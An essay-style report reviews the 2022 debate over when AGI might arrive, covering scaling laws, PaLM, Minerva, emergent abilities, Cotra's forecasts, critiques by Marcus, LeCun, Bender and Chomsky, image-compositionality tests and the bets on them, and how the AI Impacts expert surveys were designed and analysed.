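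*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule had the same effect as multiplying the training computation by a factor ranging from 1.75, for models the size of GPT-2, to 4, for models the size of PaLM. If training computation doubles every six months, as Jaime Sevilla and colleagues measured, a fourfold increase would otherwise take a year. This was a substantial gain, but developers could make it only once.

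The equation also doesn't show when the improvements would add up to AGI, because it predicts only loss. No one knew what loss a model would need to do a scientist's job, or whether any loss would be low enough. Marcus had raised a similar objection before Chinchilla appeared.

The result also suggested that a shortage of text might hold back larger models. A reader of Cotra's post cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 160 billion parameters, smaller than GPT-3. The worry was reasonable in 2022, but the estimate turned out to be too low, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

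### PaLM, chain-of-thought and Minerva

Rapidly rising benchmark scores in the first half of 2022 were probably the evidence that most impressed people who followed the field. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported in *PaLM* (2022) that their model solved 58% of a set of grade-school math word problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained on thousands of such problems, while PaLM was given only eight worked examples. Google put the average for children aged 9 to 12 at about 60%. PaLM also scored higher on average than the people who tried the same 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and deliberately varied benchmark, although the average person still did better on 35% of those tasks.

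Much of PaLM's gain in mathematics came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. For a problem in which a bus carries 31 people, 14 get off and 9 get on, an ordinary example gives only the answer, 26, while a chain-of-thought example first shows that 31 − 14 = 17 and 17 + 9 = 26. The model then writes out its own steps for the next problem. This helps because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, and later tokens can build on results it has already written down.

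In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2022) found that chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on math word problems from 18% to 57% without changing its parameters. The technique did not help small models, and the benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

Minerva's results, published at the end of June 2022, surprised forecasters. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Aitor Lewkowycz, Anders Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by further training PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They tested it on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems on which the best published score had been 6.9%.

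| System | Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one attempt per problem | 540 billion | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common answer from many attempts | 540 billion | 50.3% |

The models in all three rows have the same number of parameters. Suitable training text brought most of the improvement, and taking a vote among many attempts brought the rest. This gave forecasters a reason to expect faster progress toward AGI than the growth in model size suggested, since researchers were evidently still finding easy ways to improve existing models.

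The argument's weak point is the inference from answering exam questions to doing work. Voting is possible in MATH because every attempt ends in a short answer that a program can compare with the others, but a program cannot count votes this way among a hundred different business plans or bridge designs. Minerva also sometimes reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which does not affect the score on a test that marks only the answer but could be disastrous in engineering. School exams are informative about pupils partly because a pupil who can solve competition problems can usually also follow instructions, remember last week and notice when something is going wrong. Solving such problems did not guarantee that a language model in 2022 could do these other things.

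### Did abilities appear suddenly?

Another argument for taking short timelines seriously was that large models sometimes gained abilities without warning. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. If such jumps are common, a model that looks far from AGI might be only one or two increases in size away.

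Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's chance of getting credit is p^10.

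| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If the most tempting wrong answer has a probability of 40%, a model scores zero while its probability for the right answer climbs from 10% to 39%, then gets full marks at 41%.

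Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the sudden jump in arithmetic ability between smaller and larger GPT-3 models came from how that ability was measured. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, they found that the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match or multiple choice.

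Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, noting in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. One answer is that strict scoring is often appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so users see a useless tool become useful over a small range of model sizes. Some jumps also appear to survive a change of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures.

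Both sides can therefore be right about different tasks. The dispute affects how well people can forecast AGI, but it gives little reason to expect it earlier or later. If abilities arrive without warning, forecasters should spread their probability over more years, both early and late, because the next jump might need a model twice as large or a thousand times as large. If the underlying progress is smooth, forecasters can extend the curve, but they still have to decide which point on it counts as AGI.

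### Cotra's calculation

Cotra tried to supply that missing point by comparing computers with the brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, her 2020 report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does per second, and assume that a transformative model will need something similar. This fixes the size of the model, N.
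2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many examples a model of that size must see in training.
3. Multiply by the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it is clear whether it did well. When a language model predicts the next word, that is about one second of a person's time. For learning a difficult new skill it could be hours.
4. The result is the computation needed for training with 2020 methods. Reduce it for each later year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
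5. Estimate how much computation a developer could buy in each year, from the price of hardware and the largest sum anyone would spend.
6. The forecast date is the year in which the developer can afford the training run.

Many of the inputs are very uncertain, so Cotra used a range for each and obtained a spread of dates. She also allowed a 20% chance that no reasonable amount of computation would make the approach work.

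*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* ranked the reasons for her shift but did not divide the ten years among them. Her assumptions allow a rough calculation. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years and, as one reader recalled, that the efficiency of methods doubles at the same rate. The amount of training a fixed budget can buy therefore doubles every 15 months. The table applies that rate to three changes in the inputs. Rising budgets would make all three resulting shifts smaller.

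| Change in an input | Effect on the cost of training | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in 2020 gave over nine times more computation per dollar than she had estimated | 9.4 times cheaper | 4 years earlier |
| Horizon length falls from one hour to 32 seconds | 112 times cheaper | 8½ years earlier |
| Data must grow in proportion to N and not N^0.8, for a model 1,000 times larger than the starting point | 4 times dearer | 2½ years later |

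The first row shows a correction Cotra made because she had underestimated what hardware could already do when she wrote the report. It was unrelated to the models of 2022. The second row is an illustration, and the change it shows is larger than the one she made. In 2020 she thought a transformative model might have to be very good at learning new skills, which raised her central estimate for the horizon to several hours. By 2022 she doubted that this was necessary, so she gave more weight to short horizons, which averaged about 32 seconds.

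The third row, Chinchilla, puzzled some readers because a discovery that made language models more efficient to train moved the AGI forecast later. The delay follows from the first step of the calculation, which fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain. Chinchilla's scaling law calls for more data at that size, so training takes more compute, even though reaching a given level of performance takes less. One reader objected that a forecasting model may rely too heavily on the brain if a gain in efficiency makes it predict AGI later.

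Cotra's list began with her decision that automating AI research would be enough, followed by the shorter horizons. The published results of 2022 came well below these. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had expected that, so it raised her confidence only modestly. The fast progress on benchmarks did surprise her, and she was unsure how much weight to give it. Writing nearly four months before ChatGPT came out, she also listed as a disappointment that companies had found surprisingly few profitable uses for language models.

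Her first reason therefore needs the closest examination. She wrote that if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI developers then made the field ten times faster, the work would take one year. One reader objected that human labour is not the main thing holding AI research back. Experiments also have to wait for computers, and the recent benchmark records had come from fairly simple ideas combined with a great deal of computation. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for computers, making the other half ten times faster leaves five and a half years. Gato, PaLM and Minerva did not show which figure was closer to the truth, because none of them had done any AI research.

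## What evidence was offered that general AI was not near?

The best-known sceptics of 2022 accepted that language models and image generators were improving quickly, but doubted that more improvement of the same kind would produce general intelligence. Gary Marcus, who had founded two AI companies, made this argument most often. Yann LeCun made it too, although he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was training its own large models. The linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky raised the older question of whether a program that produces fluent text understands any of it.

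### Marcus on scale

Nautilus published Marcus's main essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in March 2022, a few weeks before PaLM and DALL-E 2 came out. PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 all use deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers.

Marcus thought that predicting words and comprehending them were different abilities, so nobody could use a scaling law to predict comprehension. He also thought that scaling laws were only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and might stop holding. He already saw signs of trouble in DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, which suggested that extra size was helping less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and in Google researchers' finding that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

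Marcus argued that networks handle new cases by their similarity to old ones. In one example, a Tesla on autopilot drove towards a man carrying a stop sign in the road, and slowed only when the driver intervened. The software could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but presumably it had seen few people carrying one. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a machine working in the open world keeps encountering them. If Marcus was right, a model's average score could rise for years while it continued to perform poorly in unusual situations.

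He wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. The rule x = y + 2 gives the right x for every y, but a network that has learned from examples is not guaranteed to be right for numbers outside those examples. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to play *NetHack*, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players cannot memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

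He also counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a success for hybrids because it combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. But this example weakens his warning. If AlphaGo is a hybrid, then DeepMind, a leading laboratory, was already willing to build hybrids when they worked, so it could have kept making progress even if pure deep learning hit a wall.

When Gato appeared, Marcus answered de Freitas in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. He cited three captions Gato had produced for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. The first was right, but the other two described players who weren't in the picture. Marcus wrote that human-level AI was "likely decades away" but gave no probability.

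### LeCun on missing concepts

LeCun joined the argument about Gato on 17 May 2022, in a post that *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reprinted in full. He wrote that scaling is helpful and necessary, but that some fundamental concepts are missing. He argued that researchers can see only the most obvious of these and don't know how many there are, so they cannot predict how long human-level AI will take.

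He named several missing abilities. Babies learn how the world works largely by watching it, and machines had no comparable way to learn. A machine would also have to predict the effects of its own actions, cope with a world that is never fully predictable, and plan at several levels, as a cook does when choosing a menu before deciding what to chop first. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* described the post as a direct response to de Freitas's claim that the game was over.

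LeCun's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Uncertainty about how many ideas are missing justifies a wide range of dates, but a wide range is still a forecast. Carmack also thought ideas were missing, and bet on fewer than six. Someone who expected one to five missing ideas, each taking roughly five years, would forecast AGI in 5 to 25 years. LeCun ruled out the early end of such a range when he wrote that the solution was "not just around the corner".

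LeCun and Marcus disagreed about the remedy, which gives their agreement about the problem some weight. LeCun wanted concepts compatible with gradient-based learning, the usual way of training networks, and he described explicit symbols as something other people believed in. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus complained that LeCun was repeating points from Marcus's own 2018 paper, which LeCun had called "mostly wrong" at the time.

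### Bender and Chomsky on understanding

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had described language models in 2021 as "stochastic parrots", programs that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. A thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020 illustrates the reasoning. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns well enough to reply as one of them would. The other then writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has no experience of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller argued that meaning connects words to something outside language, and that no one can learn this connection from the words alone.

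The argument is strongest where an answer depends on facts that the text doesn't reflect. But text reflects a great deal, and a language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people's small talk.

Chomsky based his objection on his theory of grammar. Children learn to speak from rather little evidence, and he infers that the human mind can acquire only certain kinds of language. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, so the models' fluency explains nothing about human language. They also thought the models could describe and predict but not explain.

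Even if both linguists are right, it is uncertain what their objections imply about when AGI will arrive. Most forecasters defined AGI by what a system can do, so a machine that did most mental work without understanding it, or by methods unlike a person's, would still qualify. The objections support a late date only if a lack of understanding will cause machines to fail at some kind of work. Marcus claimed that it would and specified the kind of work.

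### A cup on a spoon

*Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, published in September 2022, named compositionality as the main obstacle for AI. Compositionality is building the meaning of a whole from its parts and the way they fit together. "An astronaut rides a horse" and "a horse rides an astronaut" have the same parts but different meanings, and anyone who knows English can picture both. Image generators made this ability easy to test because a wrong combination is visible at a glance.

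Marcus, Davis and Aaronson made the first informal checks in April, in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022). They found the pictures extremely impressive but noticed problems with negation, among other things. They also pointed out that the right standard depends on the use. An artist who picks the best of ten pictures can ignore the other nine, but nobody can ignore the failures of a system that controls something dangerous.

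In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations, such as *in*, *on*, *pushing* and *helping*. They wrote five plain prompts for each relation by combining objects and characters at random, as in "a box on a knife". The model generated 18 images for each prompt, and 169 people marked the ones that matched it. On average they accepted 22% of the images, and no relation reached 50%.

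The pattern of DALL-E 2's successes was stronger evidence than its average score that it had not learned relations such as *touching* and *on*. People accepted 87% of its pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". It could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from having many examples, such as spoons in cups, in its training images, since a system that had learned a relation could apply it to any two things.

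*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested models that match pictures with captions, rather than models that draw. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four possible pairings. It passes the caption test if it scores the right caption higher for both pictures, and the picture test if it scores the right picture higher for both captions. Random scores would pass either test a quarter of the time and both tests one time in six, because passing both requires the two correct pairings to get the two highest scores.

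| | Caption test | Picture test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Best model on each test | 38% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8% |

A model can score below chance if it rates one of the photographs as more likely whatever the caption. It will then be right about one caption and wrong about the other every time, and score zero. CLIP is in the table because DALL-E 2 used a CLIP-type model to connect words with pictures, so CLIP's weakness here may explain some of DALL-E 2's mistakes.

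Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. But the people in the table, ordinary online workers who saw one picture and one caption at a time, faced the same difficulties. In 2022 the results were good evidence that the models lacked something basic, though they could not show whether the next models would lack it too.

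### Galactica

Marcus also predicted that models would go on stating falsehoods. On 15 November 2022, Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Meta said the model could summarise research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to produce confident nonsense, including invented papers attributed to real scientists and a history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after two days. LeCun, who had promoted Galactica, complained on Twitter that people had been misusing it.

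ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also invented references, yet it became hugely popular. Marcus noted in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that ChatGPT had "trounced" Meta's Galactica. People most likely received the two models differently because the companies had promised different things. Meta offered a tool for science, where a made-up citation is worse than none, while OpenAI offered a chatbot to try out. Galactica supports Marcus's claim that fluent models would say false things. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that people would put up with this for many purposes, which the sceptics had not predicted.

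### Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought slightly better language models would fix most of DALL-E 2's errors. A reader called Vitor thought the errors went to "the very heart of the issue". In June 2022 they bet $100 on who was right, with a deadline of 1 June 2025.

Alexander wrote five prompts, each with a detail that a program might attach to the wrong thing:

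- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

The best model available would draw ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one of its ten pictures was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three prompts to pass.

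In September, Alexander declared that he had won, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen, which the public could not yet use, had passed three of the bet's prompts, with robots substituted for people because Imagen refused to draw people. Many readers disagreed, and Surge AI, which supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its raters to check. They found that only the cat clearly passed. They were evenly split on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim after seeing the ratings.

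| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The final row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom the two bettors had named as referee, agreed that Alexander had won. Optimists had still expected this too soon. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the answer was no.

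Marcus had objected in 2022 that the test's five prompts were a tiny sample, that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best, and that ten attempts at each prompt was generous. With ten attempts, a model that gets one picture in ten right has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing a given prompt. Its chance of passing at least three of the five, enough to win the bet, is about 77%.

That calculation wrongly assumes that all five prompts were equally hard for the model. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that one model got nine out of ten of its cat pictures right but failed completely on other prompts. In June 2025, ChatGPT 4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly at the first attempt.

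### Five tests for 2029

Marcus's own wager was about AGI. On 31 May 2022, the day after Musk's tweet about 2029, he published terms in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to do the following:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what they want
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
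3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining up existing libraries
5. take any proof from the mathematical literature and turn it into a form that a program can verify

Musk would win the bet if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three specialist programs would not count as general AI. The stake began at $100,000 and rose to $500,000 within days as others joined, but Musk never replied.

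The list was an improvement on arguing about the word AGI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with the definition Marcus attached to it. The list still leaves room for dispute. Marcus set no percentage for "reliably", and hardly any human programmer writes 10,000 lines without a bug. Only the cooking task needs a body, so software alone could win. By July 2025 Metaculus forecasters put a 97% chance on AI completing at least three of the five tasks before 2030. That is high for tests that a leading sceptic had picked as hard, but it is a forecast, and forecasters had also been confident about the pictures.

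### The objections in late 2026

Marcus's forecast of a "wall" was wrong about performance. Minerva's jump on competition mathematics came within four months of his essay. That September, Marcus pointed out that Minerva could multiply two-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. Today's chatbots do such calculations by writing out the steps or running a short program. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the proofs came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, but that view concerned the results available early in the year. Even if the proofs were produced that way, Marcus's essay gave no reason to expect them from deep learning so soon.

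The claim that scale is not enough is harder to judge, because developers changed other things as they made models bigger after 2022. They trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, had them reason at length before answering, and connected them to search engines and to software that runs code. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". That version of the claim may well have been right, since reasoning improved most when developers changed the training. But de Freitas's list of remaining work had included better memory and new kinds of data, so he could cite the same history as support. It is also unclear whether a language model that runs programs is the hybrid Marcus wanted. It manipulates symbols, but the network has learned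 when to use them instead of following rules written by hand.

The simple failures of compositionality seen in 2022 have mostly gone. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave DALL-E 3 nearly the same 75 prompts that Conwell and Ullman had used, rewording 25 to satisfy its content rules. Average agreement for *in*, *on* and *near* rose from under 40% to over 80%. But DALL-E 3 did significantly worse when they reversed the prompts, so that a rabbit chased a tiger, and did badly on most combinations of two relations.

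Fu and colleagues suspected that the image generator still depended on how common a scene was in its training data. To check, they used a separate language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence. More likely prompts tended to get better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, so this measure explains very little of the difference in quality.

ChatGPT 4o did better than the older DALL-E 3, but Marcus reports in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that he found its limits within minutes. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It had also failed on Alexander's own new prompt, which added a newspaper headline and a basketball to the fox and the raven. Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet, but argued that developers can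 train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years.

In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from a later model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car behind them. Marcus had made the example of a horse riding an astronaut famous. One picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and the example has been public for years, but few people in 2022 would have expected such a prompt to work. Marcus has predicted that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is a much smaller claim than his original one, because finding failures now takes elaborate prompts rather than just two objects.

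His prediction that falsehoods and unreliability would persist has held up best. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The people and models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

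Some of the same article's other evidence is weaker. It cites research from 2023 to claim that even the best systems can do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but that research cannot establish what the systems of 2026 can do. Marcus's prediction was also safe because he named no error rate, so a single invented citation would keep it true. For AGI, the useful comparison is with a competent person's error rate at the same job, and no one in 2022 said how close to that rate a machine had to come.

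LeCun has kept to his position. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a later talk in Paris in which he called for systems that learn models of the world from their senses, remember consistently and plan. His claim that concepts are missing can't be disproved while people disagree about whether AGI exists, and if it arrives, he could say that the missing concepts were among whatever was new since 2022. His list of abilities is a more useful test. AI agents now meet part of it by planning and carrying out long tasks on computers, though mostly in words rather than the abstract representations he asked for. Learning about the physical world by watching, as a baby does, seems further off.

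Bender's argument has become difficult to apply because developers now train their main models on pictures and sound as well as text, while the octopus in her thought experiment had only text. Test scores cannot settle her conceptual claim that form alone cannot yield meaning, but experiments can test one of Chomsky's claims, that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on artificially altered versions of it, some with scrambled word order and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned real English more easily, which counts against Chomsky's claim.

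Marcus thinks the record vindicates him. In November 2023 he wrote that "in some core sense not a lot has changed", and in a later interview with Communications of the ACM he took credit for speaking of diminishing returns in 2022. Alexander disagrees. In his view, people keep naming things they say a machine could never do without real understanding, and machines keep doing them by matching deeper patterns. One of Marcus's critics on Astral Codex Ten noted that current models easily handle the questions Marcus had once used to show that GPT-2 was unreliable.

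Marcus replied, first in 2022, that the particular prompts don't matter but the general weakness does. He is partly right, because a model can learn the answers to famous questions. But those prompts were his evidence for the general weakness. When each new set of failures disappears within a few years, the next set still shows that the current model is unreliable, but it is poor evidence that the method cannot be improved.

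## What did AI researchers say when they were surveyed?

De Freitas, Marcus and LeCun were unusually outspoken, so their quarrel did not show what most AI researchers believed. AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group between 12 June and 3 August 2022, after PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 had appeared but before Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. It listed everyone who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, randomly assigned each person to its own survey or another team's, and emailed those in its group whose addresses it could find. It contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) replied.

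The researchers' combined answers in 2022 gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better than people) by 2059. That was only two years earlier than the 2061 date from the 2016 survey, though the period between the surveys included GPT-3 and most of the results that impressed Cotra. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. If the announcements of spring 2022 had excited researchers in general, the excitement had little visible effect on this figure.

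### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts did not ask people for a single year. Each respondent to the HLMI question gave three points on a timeline, in one of two ways. Some received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. Others received three dates (in the 2016 survey 10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and gave a probability for each. To turn these answers into one date, AI Impacts took three steps:

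1. It fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and a program picks the pair that brings it closest to the answers.
2. It averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, giving every person equal weight.
3. It found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents, all invented. Clara expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. David gives 13, 40 and 93 years, and Emma gives 32, 100 and 233. Their answers all fit gamma curves with a shape of 2, for which the chance that HLMI has arrived after t years is

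1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ)

The scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. It is 6 for Clara, 24 for David and 60 for Emma.

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 34 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% | 85% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| David | 7% | 20% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Emma | 1% | 4% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Average | 19% | 36% | 47% | 50% | 54% |

The group's date is 34 years away, earlier than David's median of 40 years and much earlier than the average of the three medians, 50 years. This method limits the influence of extreme answers. If Emma's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the average of the medians would rise to 350 years, but the group's date would move only to about 41 years away.

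The method also cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pointed this out about their own survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They used the same kind of curves, but combined them by taking the median shape and median scale of all the respondents and drawing a single curve from those. In the example, that would reproduce David's curve and put the date 40 years away.

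When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers, the date came out as 2058 instead of 2061. The choice of method shifted the date by three years, more than the change AI Impacts found between 2016 and 2022. In December 2024, AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how best to analyse these forecasts.

### How much the wording matters

*2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) gives separate results for the two versions of the HLMI question. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance 29 years away, in about 2051, while those asked for probabilities put it 46 years away, in about 2068. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the 17-year gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in outlook between the groups. Someone with a settled timeline should give the same curve in either version, so most respondents apparently had no such timeline.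 The published date of 2059 is a compromise between the two results.

The same effect had appeared in 2016 and in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated that asking for years made timelines 57% shorter. It also affects forecasts of much easier milestones than HLMI. Scott Alexander gives an example from the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, his 2023 essay on these forecasts. Researchers said 2020 when asked for the year when there would be an even chance that AI could do a certain image-classification task, but they said 50% when asked how likely this was by 2026.

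Asking about full automation of labor instead of HLMI had an even larger effect, making the forecast date about a century later in 2022. The choice of question also affected whether researchers seemed to have become more optimistic or more pessimistic about progress. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly closer, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164.

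Alexander suspects that respondents made up their opinions on the spot. He compares them with Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". A committed supporter or opponent would have given the same answer to both questions, but people without a firm view could be swayed by the wording. Many of the AI researchers had built vision programs or robot arms for a living. That work didn't necessarily make them experts in the future of AI, and they may never have considered when machines would replace all human labour.

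### Two other surveys published in 2022

Zhang and colleagues published their results in June 2022, as excitement about AI was growing, but they had collected nearly all the answers in the autumn of 2019. A technical fault had left questions out of some surveys, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020, before GPT-3 came out. They had written to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 20% replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts.

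The group gave "human-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues defined this as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This target is easier than beating every worker at every task, so it should have an earlier date, but the two dates were almost the same. Forecasts depended strongly on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability, but barely on which target they were given.

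Unusually, the study included a panel of 49 people who had also answered in 2016. Most surveys question a fresh group each time, so their averages may move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect, and a panel avoids it. In a little over three years, the panel's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Still, it does not support the idea that, before 2020, individual researchers were steadily moving their forecasts earlier.

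In May and June 2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on natural language processing, the field that produced language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree, but did not ask them when AGI would arrive.

One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computation that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, although respondents guessed on average that 47% would. They greatly overestimated support for De Freitas's view, probably because its supporters were well known and their models were in the news. But a small majority, 57%, agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards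 AGI, so many researchers evidently thought the field was getting closer without believing that scaling alone would achieve it.

### After ChatGPT

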